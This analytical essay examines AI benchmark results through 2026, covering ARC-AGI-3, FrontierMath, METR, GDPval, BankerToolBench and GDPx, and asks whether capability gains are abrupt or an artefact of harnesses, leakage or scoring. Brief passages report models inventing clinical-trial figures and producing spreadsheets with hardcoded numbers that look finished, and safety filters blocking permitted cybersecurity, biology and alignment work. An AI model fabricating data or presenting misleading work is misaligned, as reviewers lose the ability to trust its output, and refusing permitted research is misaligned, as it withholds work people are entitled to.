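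*Rising Tides* also suggests that raters on Prolific probably guessed they were grading AI and adjusted their standards. That could raise or lower the success rate, but it would only change the slope if the adjustment depended on task length. Another of its objections is that GPT-4 was told to consider technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months when it chose tasks. This affected which tasks entered the study, but the raters still judged answers from existing models.

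METR's slope also has weaknesses. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived software tasks and for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long, a range that includes the median MIT task of two and a half hours. These criticisms make METR's slope less certain, but they don't readily explain why it is so steep, because random errors in METR's human times would have made it flatter.

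The form of the tasks seems the most likely main cause, with lenient grading of long answers contributing to an unknown extent. Having several workers grade each answer would show how much they disagree. The researchers could test how much the short format matters by asking models to produce the complete presentation or programme instead of a 700-word answer.

### Abrupt gains that task length can't reveal

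Mertens and colleagues identify a crashing wave by a steep fall in success rates as tasks get longer. This method works if models master tasks in order of length. But models may instead master tasks skill by skill, in which case gains could be sudden even if the curve is flat.

Suppose text-based work depends on 50 skills, and each skill is needed for tasks of every length from five minutes to a week. Models master one new skill every two months, going from always failing to always succeeding at the tasks that depend on it. After four years they have mastered 24 skills and succeed on 48% of tasks at every length, so the curve of success against task length is flat. Average success has risen by a steady 12 percentage points a year, but a worker whose job depends on a single skill would still see AI go from useless to reliable in two months.

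The study couldn't detect this pattern. Each O*NET task has about nine ratings, spread over 41 models and usually two scenarios, which is too few to show when models learned to do the task. The steady rise in average success can't show this either.

In the April version, about three quarters of the 22 job families had slopes statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the steepest, for personal care and service, was 0.93. These results narrow the possibilities only a little, because a job family is much broader than a task family. Legal work, for example, includes drafting contracts, researching precedents and preparing witnesses, and models could master these at different times without visibly changing how success varies with task length.

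Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could explain the flat slope. If they were large enough to flatten a true slope of 1.08 to 0.27, they would also flatten the trend over time by the same factor of four. The average success rate would then take 10.7 years to rise from 10% to 90%, while a typical single task would take about 2.7 years. To explain the whole difference between the two slopes, the difficulty of equally long tasks would need a standard deviation of more than six log-odds. A model that succeeds half the time on a task of average difficulty would then almost always succeed on a task one standard deviation easier and almost always fail on a task one standard deviation harder.

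METR's data provide some evidence for differences of this kind, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. The MIT data provide some evidence against differences between occupations being responsible. When Mertens and colleagues controlled for occupation in the April version, the slope fell from 0.31 to 0.22, whereas removing a source of hidden variation should have made it steeper. Differences between skills within an occupation could still matter, since the control doesn't remove them.

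Scoring all 41 models on the same 300 scenarios, with several scenarios for each skill, could show whether models improve gradually on a narrow group of tasks or start succeeding on most of them at once. This would take 12,300 ratings, about a fifth of the number the researchers already have.

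## Where sudden gains on narrow task families come from

The MIT ratings cover thousands of job tasks, but too few of each kind to show whether models master any one kind suddenly. Two narrow benchmarks clearly show sudden gains. The best score rose from a few percent or less to almost 100% within six months on ARC-AGI-3 and within fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The models improved on both, but changes to the software around them and to the tests also raised the scores.

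### The two jumps

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made up of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The test has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on half of the private games.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a fairly efficient human player, and the ratio is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions on a level gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as the human player, would score 0.7%.

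| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the paper, and the July 24 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The first rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because ARC Prize changed its default prompt to invite models to keep notes and did not retest six earlier models, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

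Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October. For November, it lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't separate results from the two harnesses, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's context management.

The best score had tripled by June 1 and then rose fivefold by July 9, though on a chart from 0% to 100% it looks flat until July. Anyone tracking the ratios between successive best scores would have had only a few weeks' warning.

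A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model in July 2025 solved 6.3% of Tier 4, or three of the 48 private problems. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%, and Google reported 48% in May 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, solving all but one of its 41 private problems.

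### What the harness contributed

ARC Prize's original harness gave every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI found that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI ran this test and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also show a large effect.

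| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private games | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 come from changing Astra's harness and picking its best run. The harness and the model affect each other, so this split isn't fixed. Better memory raised Sol's score by 25 points on the easier public games and Astra's by 36 points on the private ones.

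Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers warn Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection is weak for the 62.7% score, because every developer uses the same standard harness. A 55-point gain in eight weeks on a common interface is strong evidence that the model itself improved at these games.

A more elaborate harness can largely compensate for a weaker model. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't transfer to unseen ones. Its example only partly supports this, because the harness worked almost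 perfectly on one of the two games even though it was designed for neither.

Memory and programming tools alone were not enough for a high score. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that OpenClaw, a general harness with both, reached only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had entries between 85% and 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect result for Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official test. Developers report these scores themselves, and the public games are a poor basis for comparison because anyone can study them. ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

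The higher figure is closer to what a customer would get, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and summaries in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. But the standard harness is better for measuring how fast models improve, because it keeps differences between harnesses from affecting the comparison.

### More computation per task

A model can also score higher by using more computation on each problem. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Yet the maximum-effort run cost less, at $26,000 compared with $38,000 for the low-effort run, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer turns. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% and cost almost $50,000. With OpenAI's context management, scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% across effort levels.

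Higher spending is unlikely to explain most of the ARC-AGI-3 jump. Opus 4.8's run in June cost about $10,000. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost 2.6 times as much and scored about 40 times as high. Cost still matters to anyone who wants to replace human work. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Computation probably matters more on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, after models had begun running out of tokens more often. A model that runs out before submitting an answer gets no credit, so the old budget may have hidden some ability. Epoch AI reran only some recent, high-performing models with the larger budget. Part of the rise in scores between July 2025 and the following year may therefore come from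 the budget increase.

Repeated attempts can add a few points too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded raises the total to eight and the score from 13% to 17%.

### Training on checkable tasks and on similar tasks

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This is easiest when software can check the result, as it can on both benchmarks. A FrontierMath answer is a short program whose output a grader compares with the solution, and an ARC-AGI-3 game records when a player completes a level.

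*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly during training. ARC Prize bases this partly on its first test, ARC-AGI-1, which uses static grid puzzles. Larger models made little progress on it for years, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began reasoning at length before answering. The timing fits the argument, but those models also used more computation on each puzzle, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. The developers of Opus 5 and Astra haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to estimate how much it contributed to the recent jumps.

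Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test. They can have a model write thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and learn from the reasoning that worked. With enough practice puzzles, few test items will be unfamiliar to the model, even if it has never seen them. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the puzzles' numbers stand for, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colour code. This suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in Gemini's training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

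Specialised training can produce high scores without broad ability. The winner of a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% with a model of only four billion parameters, which was trained on artificial puzzles and then trained further during the test. In a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3, the best entry was a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games through what amounts to an informed search for winning moves.

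ARC Prize designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the public ones. It also checked for overlap between games. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. These precautions protect against training on the public games, but less well against a developer that builds thousands of games of its own.

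By mid-November, about ten weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models scoring above 97%. The scores fit two explanations. The three companies may have made similar advances in general training, or each may have started training its models on this kind of game once the benchmark became prominent.

### Leaked questions

When test questions or their answers are in the training data, a model can score well from memory. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs of this in MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exams. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and found a close match, together with the correct answer, for 13.8%. They then had GPT-4o write two new versions of 100 other questions, one that paraphrased the question and one that described its key people or concepts indirectly instead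 of naming them.

Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered all three versions. When the wording was indirect, accuracy on law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. Accuracy also fell by 19.8 percentage points on ethics questions, 5.1 on mathematics and 2.1 on history.

The law result is a reason to distrust exam scores, but it is weak evidence of leakage. The percentages correspond to about 16 questions, so a few bad rewordings could account for much of the drop. Exact terms often matter in legal questions, and an indirect description may leave out a detail that decides the answer or be harder to follow. The pattern across subjects doesn't fit leakage well either. Professional law isn't among the 15 subjects with the most matches online, and mathematics fell little although science and technical subjects had the most matches overall. The average drop is also uncertain. Reddy M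 and Karmakar report a starting accuracy of 61.5% when they average by model and 66.0% when they average by subject, which makes the drop either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

The third test hid a word in each question or one of the wrong answers and asked the models to restore it. It flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised. This figure probably overstates memorisation, since a capable reader can often guess a missing word from the sentence. The six models tested are also all older than the ones behind the recent jumps.

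Leakage was a particular concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of them were among those 20. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11% of the problems OpenAI had, the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. These numbers are small. Astra's result is more convincing because, if it missed only one problem in the whole private set, it missed at most one of the 20 that Epoch AI held back.

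### Errors in the test

A faulty test can make a late jump look larger than it was. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set, which Epoch AI released on June 12 after changing 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

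If each of those 19 errors had made it impossible to earn the point, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set. A score of 48% would then mean solving about 77% of the sound problems. On that assumption, the improvement from May to September was about 20 points rather than 50. The true figure is probably in between, because some errors may not have affected the scoring. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same.

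A smaller correction in January 2026 shows how such errors can hide progress. Epoch AI found an error in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and regraded the earlier answers, which showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. A single problem counted for two percentage points, which mattered when the best scores were below 20%.

Corrections to the benchmark don't explain the whole rise. Even if only 62% of the original problems were sound, the three solved in July 2025 were just a tenth or so of those.

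ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this criticism because ARC Prize included a game only if at least two people had completed it on their first try. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

### Whether the gains carry over

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but its initial score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index was almost exactly in line with a steady gain of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150. Either the jump was confined to a fairly narrow range of tasks, or it showed up much less strongly on other tests. Astra also trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, though it did well on unfamiliar games.

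The three ARC benchmarks offer a closer comparison, since they come from the same designers and all aim to measure reasoning about new problems.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are nearly level on the first two ARC-AGI tests and 70 points apart on the third. Different harnesses could explain some of that gap. But Sol and Opus 5 both ran on the standard harness, and Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 and only about a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-3. Mastering the static puzzles evidently did not make a model good at the interactive games. In the static puzzles, a model infers the rule from a few worked examples,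 whereas in the games it has to find the rules by exploring.

The failures before the jump suggest why one missing skill can matter so much. To win a game, a player has to explore, work out the rules, choose a goal and plan the moves. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.8 could see a game as a system of interacting objects and pass early levels, but then committed to a wrong sub-goal. A model can be good at most of these skills and still lose. Once the strongest models understand a game's rules, they usually finish in about as many actions as a person. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

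Researchers saw signs of a more general skill in how the newer models played the games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, controls and plans. Writing down a precise model of an unfamiliar system would be useful in many jobs. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

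Professional work often lacks both fixed rules and an automatic check. If training works best on checkable problems, that could explain why, in METR's November 2026 update, models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. On legal work, OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, which sells legal AI, praising the model for noticing unsupported assumptions. This is a business partner's opinion and includes no success rate.

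To measure carry-over directly, a developer could take two copies of a model, train one further on checkable mathematics problems, and give both the same tasks in law, medicine and programming. With everything else equal, any difference in their results would come from the extra training. Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate this effect.

### Telling a real jump from an artefact

Testing a model on held-out variants of a task is the most direct way to check whether its gains came from memorisation or narrow practice. For ARC-AGI-3, testers could build one set of new games that keeps the rules of the private games and changes only their colours and layout, and a second set with rules that appear in none of the existing games. A model that had memorised particular games would do badly on both sets. A model that had practised heavily on similar games might do well on the first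 set but fail on the second.

Testing for memorisation by rewording exam questions requires a comparison group. Researchers could have lawyers write indirect versions of old exam questions and of new ones that no model could have seen in training. The lawyers would have to confirm that each version kept the same correct answer. If accuracy fell by 20 points on both sets, the indirect wording would be harder. A much larger fall on the old questions would suggest memorisation.

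Testers can isolate the effect of the harness by running the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, on the same private tasks and with the same limit on computation. For OpenAI's two models on the private games, three of these four results exist, and only Sol with context management is missing. The same approach works for corrected problem sets. Epoch AI has rescored some earlier models on the new FrontierMath, so a curve drawn only from scores on that version would show the jump without the effect of the corrections.

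Partial credit would show whether models were improving before their scores rose. ARC Prize could report the share of levels completed alongside its efficiency score. FrontierMath gives one point or none, so mathematicians would have to grade the intermediate steps of failed solutions. If those grades had been rising since July 2025, the models were improving gradually before the final score showed it. If the grades also stayed near zero until 2026, the scoring would be a much less likely explanation for the abrupt gain.

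## What changes when a test becomes a whole assignment

A puzzle game or a mathematics problem comes with everything needed to solve it. A professional assignment often starts with a brief request and a folder of files, many of them irrelevant, and ends when a client accepts the result. Tests of whole assignments can therefore include work that exam questions leave out: finding the relevant facts, resolving contradictions between sources, deciding what the client needs, and delivering work that nobody has to fix. The best scores on these tests range from 0% to 74%, depending on the tasks, how much of this extra work they involve, and how strictly graders judge the result.

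### Real deliverables with full instructions

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of occupational work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), includes little of the extra work that a whole assignment involves. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that an expert made in response. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison.

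OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to a report for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

A deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When other graders reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, about one in six of all its deliverables were probably unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, the second graders preferred GPT-5's version, which shows how much these judgments vary.

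The score also depends on whether the expert used AI. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) repeated the 220 comparisons with a newer model, GLM 5.2, and collected a second set of deliverables from experts who had used AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat these about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI. The size of the drop is uncertain because an AI judge made the comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 they checked. But a model that equals an unaided professional may still add little for professionals who already use AI.

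### Finding the facts

A GDPval prompt comes with only the information needed for the task. In APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, the relevant files sit among duplicates and half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham describe a task where the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The task's folder also contains an unrelated client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU.

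AA-Briefcase, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, requires a much larger search. It simulates four business projects, each lasting several weeks. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the 91 tasks draw on nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Graders check each deliverable against a list of criteria, and Artificial Analysis counted the files a model would have to read to meet each one.

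The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Some of this drop may occur because a conclusion that draws on five documents is usually harder to reach, even with all five at hand. Weaker models' scores fell more as the number of files grew.

### Resolving contradictions

The files in AA-Briefcase also contradict each other, as a company's records often do. Real company data causes similar problems in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of junior bankers' work built with 502 current and former investment bankers. Companies report late, leave gaps, and publish earnings under more than one definition. A banker who compares two companies has to notice when their figures measure different things.

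Models sometimes introduce contradictions themselves. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a slide deck that gave a company's revenue for the same period as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. In another task, a model found no clinical trial data in a company's filings and made some up. Invented numbers accounted for 13% of the failures that Lau and colleagues analysed for GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested. Such numbers may do more harm than a visible gap, because a reviewer has no reason to look for the missing source.

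None of these results isolates the effect of contradictory sources. Testers could measure it by running the same tasks twice, once with the original files and once after an expert had removed the contradictions.

### Deciding what the client needs

GDPval prompts explain in detail what to produce and often where to find the data. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter versions, about 42% as long on average. These left out hints about where to look, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This experiment is the most direct evidence that full instructions raise GDPval scores.

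BankerToolBench prompts are closer to the requests that junior bankers receive, but still spell out some conventions that an experienced banker would know. When the researchers added more of this background, scores rose significantly. Part of what looks like weak financial reasoning may therefore be missing information about how a particular firm does things. A firm could supply that information by writing down its conventions, which would cost less than waiting for a better model.

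In AA-Briefcase, weaker models most often failed by overlooking files, submitting unusable work, or submitting nothing. Stronger models more often produced a proper deliverable that missed some requirements, including ones that appeared only in the source files.

A professional who is unsure what a client wants can ask. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index (a test built from freelance projects), the model can't, because it receives one prompt and submits one answer. These tests also leave out much of the working day. The professionals surveyed for *APEX-Agents* (2026) spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs, and the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. The survey informed the choice of tasks, so even a perfect score would cover work that takes up less than half of these people's time.

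### Work that needs no repair

BankerToolBench has the most detailed evidence on whether the AI's work was usable. Its 100 tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. A typical assignment is to build a spreadsheet model of a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer acquires a company mostly with borrowed money. The spreadsheet has to work so that the buyer can test different prices and loan terms. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and weighted them from 1 for a nice extra to 10 for a critical requirement. An AI grader applied the criteria and agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other.

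The bankers also judged the outputs directly:

| Bankers' verdict | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Ready to send to a client | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

Despite these verdicts, the bankers preferred building on the AI output to discarding it in 69% of their responses, although only 16% of GPT-5.4's outputs met the researchers' own standard for a useful starting point. The bankers may have been willing to start from a draft that needed most of its content replaced.

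Some defects are hard to see. Claude Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked polished, but most of the key figures were typed in rather than calculated. If a banker changed the purchase price, those figures would not update. A reviewer who looked only at a printout would miss the problem and approve a spreadsheet the banker couldn't use.

Checking takes time even when the work is good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and starts again whenever it isn't good enough:

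expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H

An expert working alone would need 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's result took 109. GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times faster than the expert, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster because the expert had to review each result and only 39% passed. With the same working and review times, a model that passed 74% of the time would make the process about 1.8 times faster. A model that always passed would make it only 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still spend almost two hours checking each result.

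The calculation understates how useful models are in one way, because an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the harm done by serious errors that the reviewer misses.

### Zeros in law and finance

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published GDPx, which tests models in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, software, law and finance. Under30CEO describes a finance task set in a simulated private equity deal, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to search roughly 2,000 files for the facts it needs. Each task has a default time limit of eight hours.

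The best overall score was 12%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon got 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Under30CEO reports that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish article, is consistent with this but more specific. It reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

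The overall score gives each field equal weight, so two zeros lower it considerably. Opus 5.5 averaged 14.7% over the other nine fields. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Without those three fields, Astra moves into first place.

A score of zero in law doesn't show how close the models came. They may have made one serious error per assignment or been unable to do the work at all.

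The tasks came from 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers. Low scores in a field suggest that developers need more data for it, so these companies benefit from difficult tests. SemiAnalysis accepted only partners whose tasks passed its quality checks the first time, which protects against broken tasks but not against unusually hard ones. Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, has a similar interest because it supplies professionals who help train and evaluate models. These incentives are a reason to want independent professionals to judge whether the tasks are typical of their work, although the incentives don't make the results wrong.

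### Why the scores are so far apart

The table gives each test's best published score and scoring method. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, mostly multimedia work such as animations and 3D models.

| Test | Length of task | Best score | What counts as success | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours for a person | 74% | Experts judge the work at least equal to an expert's | February 2026 |
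| APEX-Agents | 2 hours for a person | 30% | An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts | February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours for a person | 4% | Experts judge the work at least equal to a freelancer's | February 2026 |
| BankerToolBench | 5 hours for a person | 0% | Bankers would send the work to a client unchanged | April 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | One step in a project of several weeks | 3% | The work meets every criterion | June 2026 |
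| GDPx | Up to 8 hours for the model | 12% | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others | November 2026 |

The entry for GDPx is based on menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, which reports that the scoring rule varies by field and that each published score is the average of three attempts.

Harder tasks can produce a large gap on their own. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use similar scoring, and both supply only the information needed, yet their best scores in the same month were 70 points apart. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take four times as long as GDPval's tasks and require skills that language models have had less success with, such as producing video and 3D models. Poor tools also contributed to the gap, because some of the models used a Linux desktop that can't run programs such as Photoshop and had to work with less capable substitutes. The first tests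 also had a one-hour limit. After the testers extended it and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Newer models may do much better, since most of the strongest current systems came out after these results.

BankerToolBench shows the effect of strict scoring most clearly because it applies different standards to the same model on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 earned 58% of the weighted points. Its work met the bar for a useful starting point on 16% of tasks and met every critical criterion on 2%, but none of it was ready for a client. Requiring a model to pass every criterion is especially demanding when each task has about 150.

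Missing context seems to matter less than either of these, at least in AA-Briefcase. The strongest models failed about 45% of the criteria that required nothing beyond the prompt, so most of their failures would probably remain even with the right files. The 3% all-pass score means meeting every criterion on about three of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria, which suggests that models fail because the tasks are difficult rather than because the all-pass rule is strict.

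GDPx combines all three influences and adds safety filters, so we can't tell from its 12% how much each one contributes. SemiAnalysis could separate them by running each task again with only the relevant files and grading both versions with partial credit as well as all-or-nothing.

Some tests also contain harder tasks than professionals face on a typical working day. Mercor used language models to make APEX-Agents tasks more difficult during review, and Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. BankerToolBench's tasks are more likely to be typical, because Lau and colleagues surveyed bankers about how they spend their time and chose tasks to match. A model that scores low on a deliberately difficult test may still do well on the routine part of a job.

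### Whether the same models lead

Scores on a self-contained test could be misleadingly high and still identify the best model. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval, in the same harness as AA-Briefcase, which makes their rankings easier to compare. Both use Elo ratings, which turn head-to-head comparisons into points, as in chess.

In late 2026, twelve entries appear in the top 15 of both Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* and its *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Some are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Counting each model only once, at its highest reasoning effort, leaves nine entries and raises the correlation to 0.75.

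These figures probably understate how well the tests would agree across all models, because nearly equal models are hard to rank. On GDPval-AA, the top six entries are within 36 points of each other, and each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Including much weaker models would almost certainly raise the correlation.

But some differences are too large to be noise. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only ten points behind Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, so under the usual Elo formula it should win about 49% of their comparisons. On AA-Briefcase it is 124 points behind and should win about a third. A company that judged the two by the self-contained test would consider them about equal, and might be disappointed with Kimi K3.1 Pro when the work involved hundreds of emails.

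Gemini 3.5 Flash is second on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* with 47.1%, but it scored about 720 points below the leader on AA-Briefcase when that benchmark launched. Comparisons with GDPx are harder to interpret because each model there used its developer's own harness where possible. Astra came third on GDPx but is outside the top 15 on both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase.

### Too early to tell abrupt from gradual

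GDPval covers enough generations of models to show a trend, which is gradual. The trend is an average over 44 occupations, though, with only five graded tasks for each, so a jump in any one occupation could go unnoticed.

APEX-Agents scores have risen quickly. The best score was 30% in February 2026, and by late November Qwen4 Max had reached 59.1% on Artificial Analysis' version, which uses a different harness that may explain part of the rise. On the same version, Qwen4 Max beat Qwen3.8 Max, whose label suggests a version from early September, by almost 17 points. That gap could be the start of an abrupt rise or the result of one unusually good release, and it will take more releases to tell which.

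AA-Briefcase has had at least one large jump between models from the same developer. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported a rating 727 points above that of Kimi K2.6, which under the usual Elo formula means Kimi K3 would win more than 98% of comparisons between the two. However, Kimi K3 was catching up to other models and still finished slightly behind the leader. Ratings from before and after September can't be plotted on a single curve, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale that month. An Elo rating can also rise indefinitely without showing how many tasks a model completes correctly.

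BankerToolBench results come from a single study of nine models, but they hint at how a strict score can lag behind a lenient one. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 29% of the weighted points but produced a useful starting point on none of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 54% and produced one on 10%. If later models keep gaining points steadily, the share of usable work could rise much faster than it has so far.

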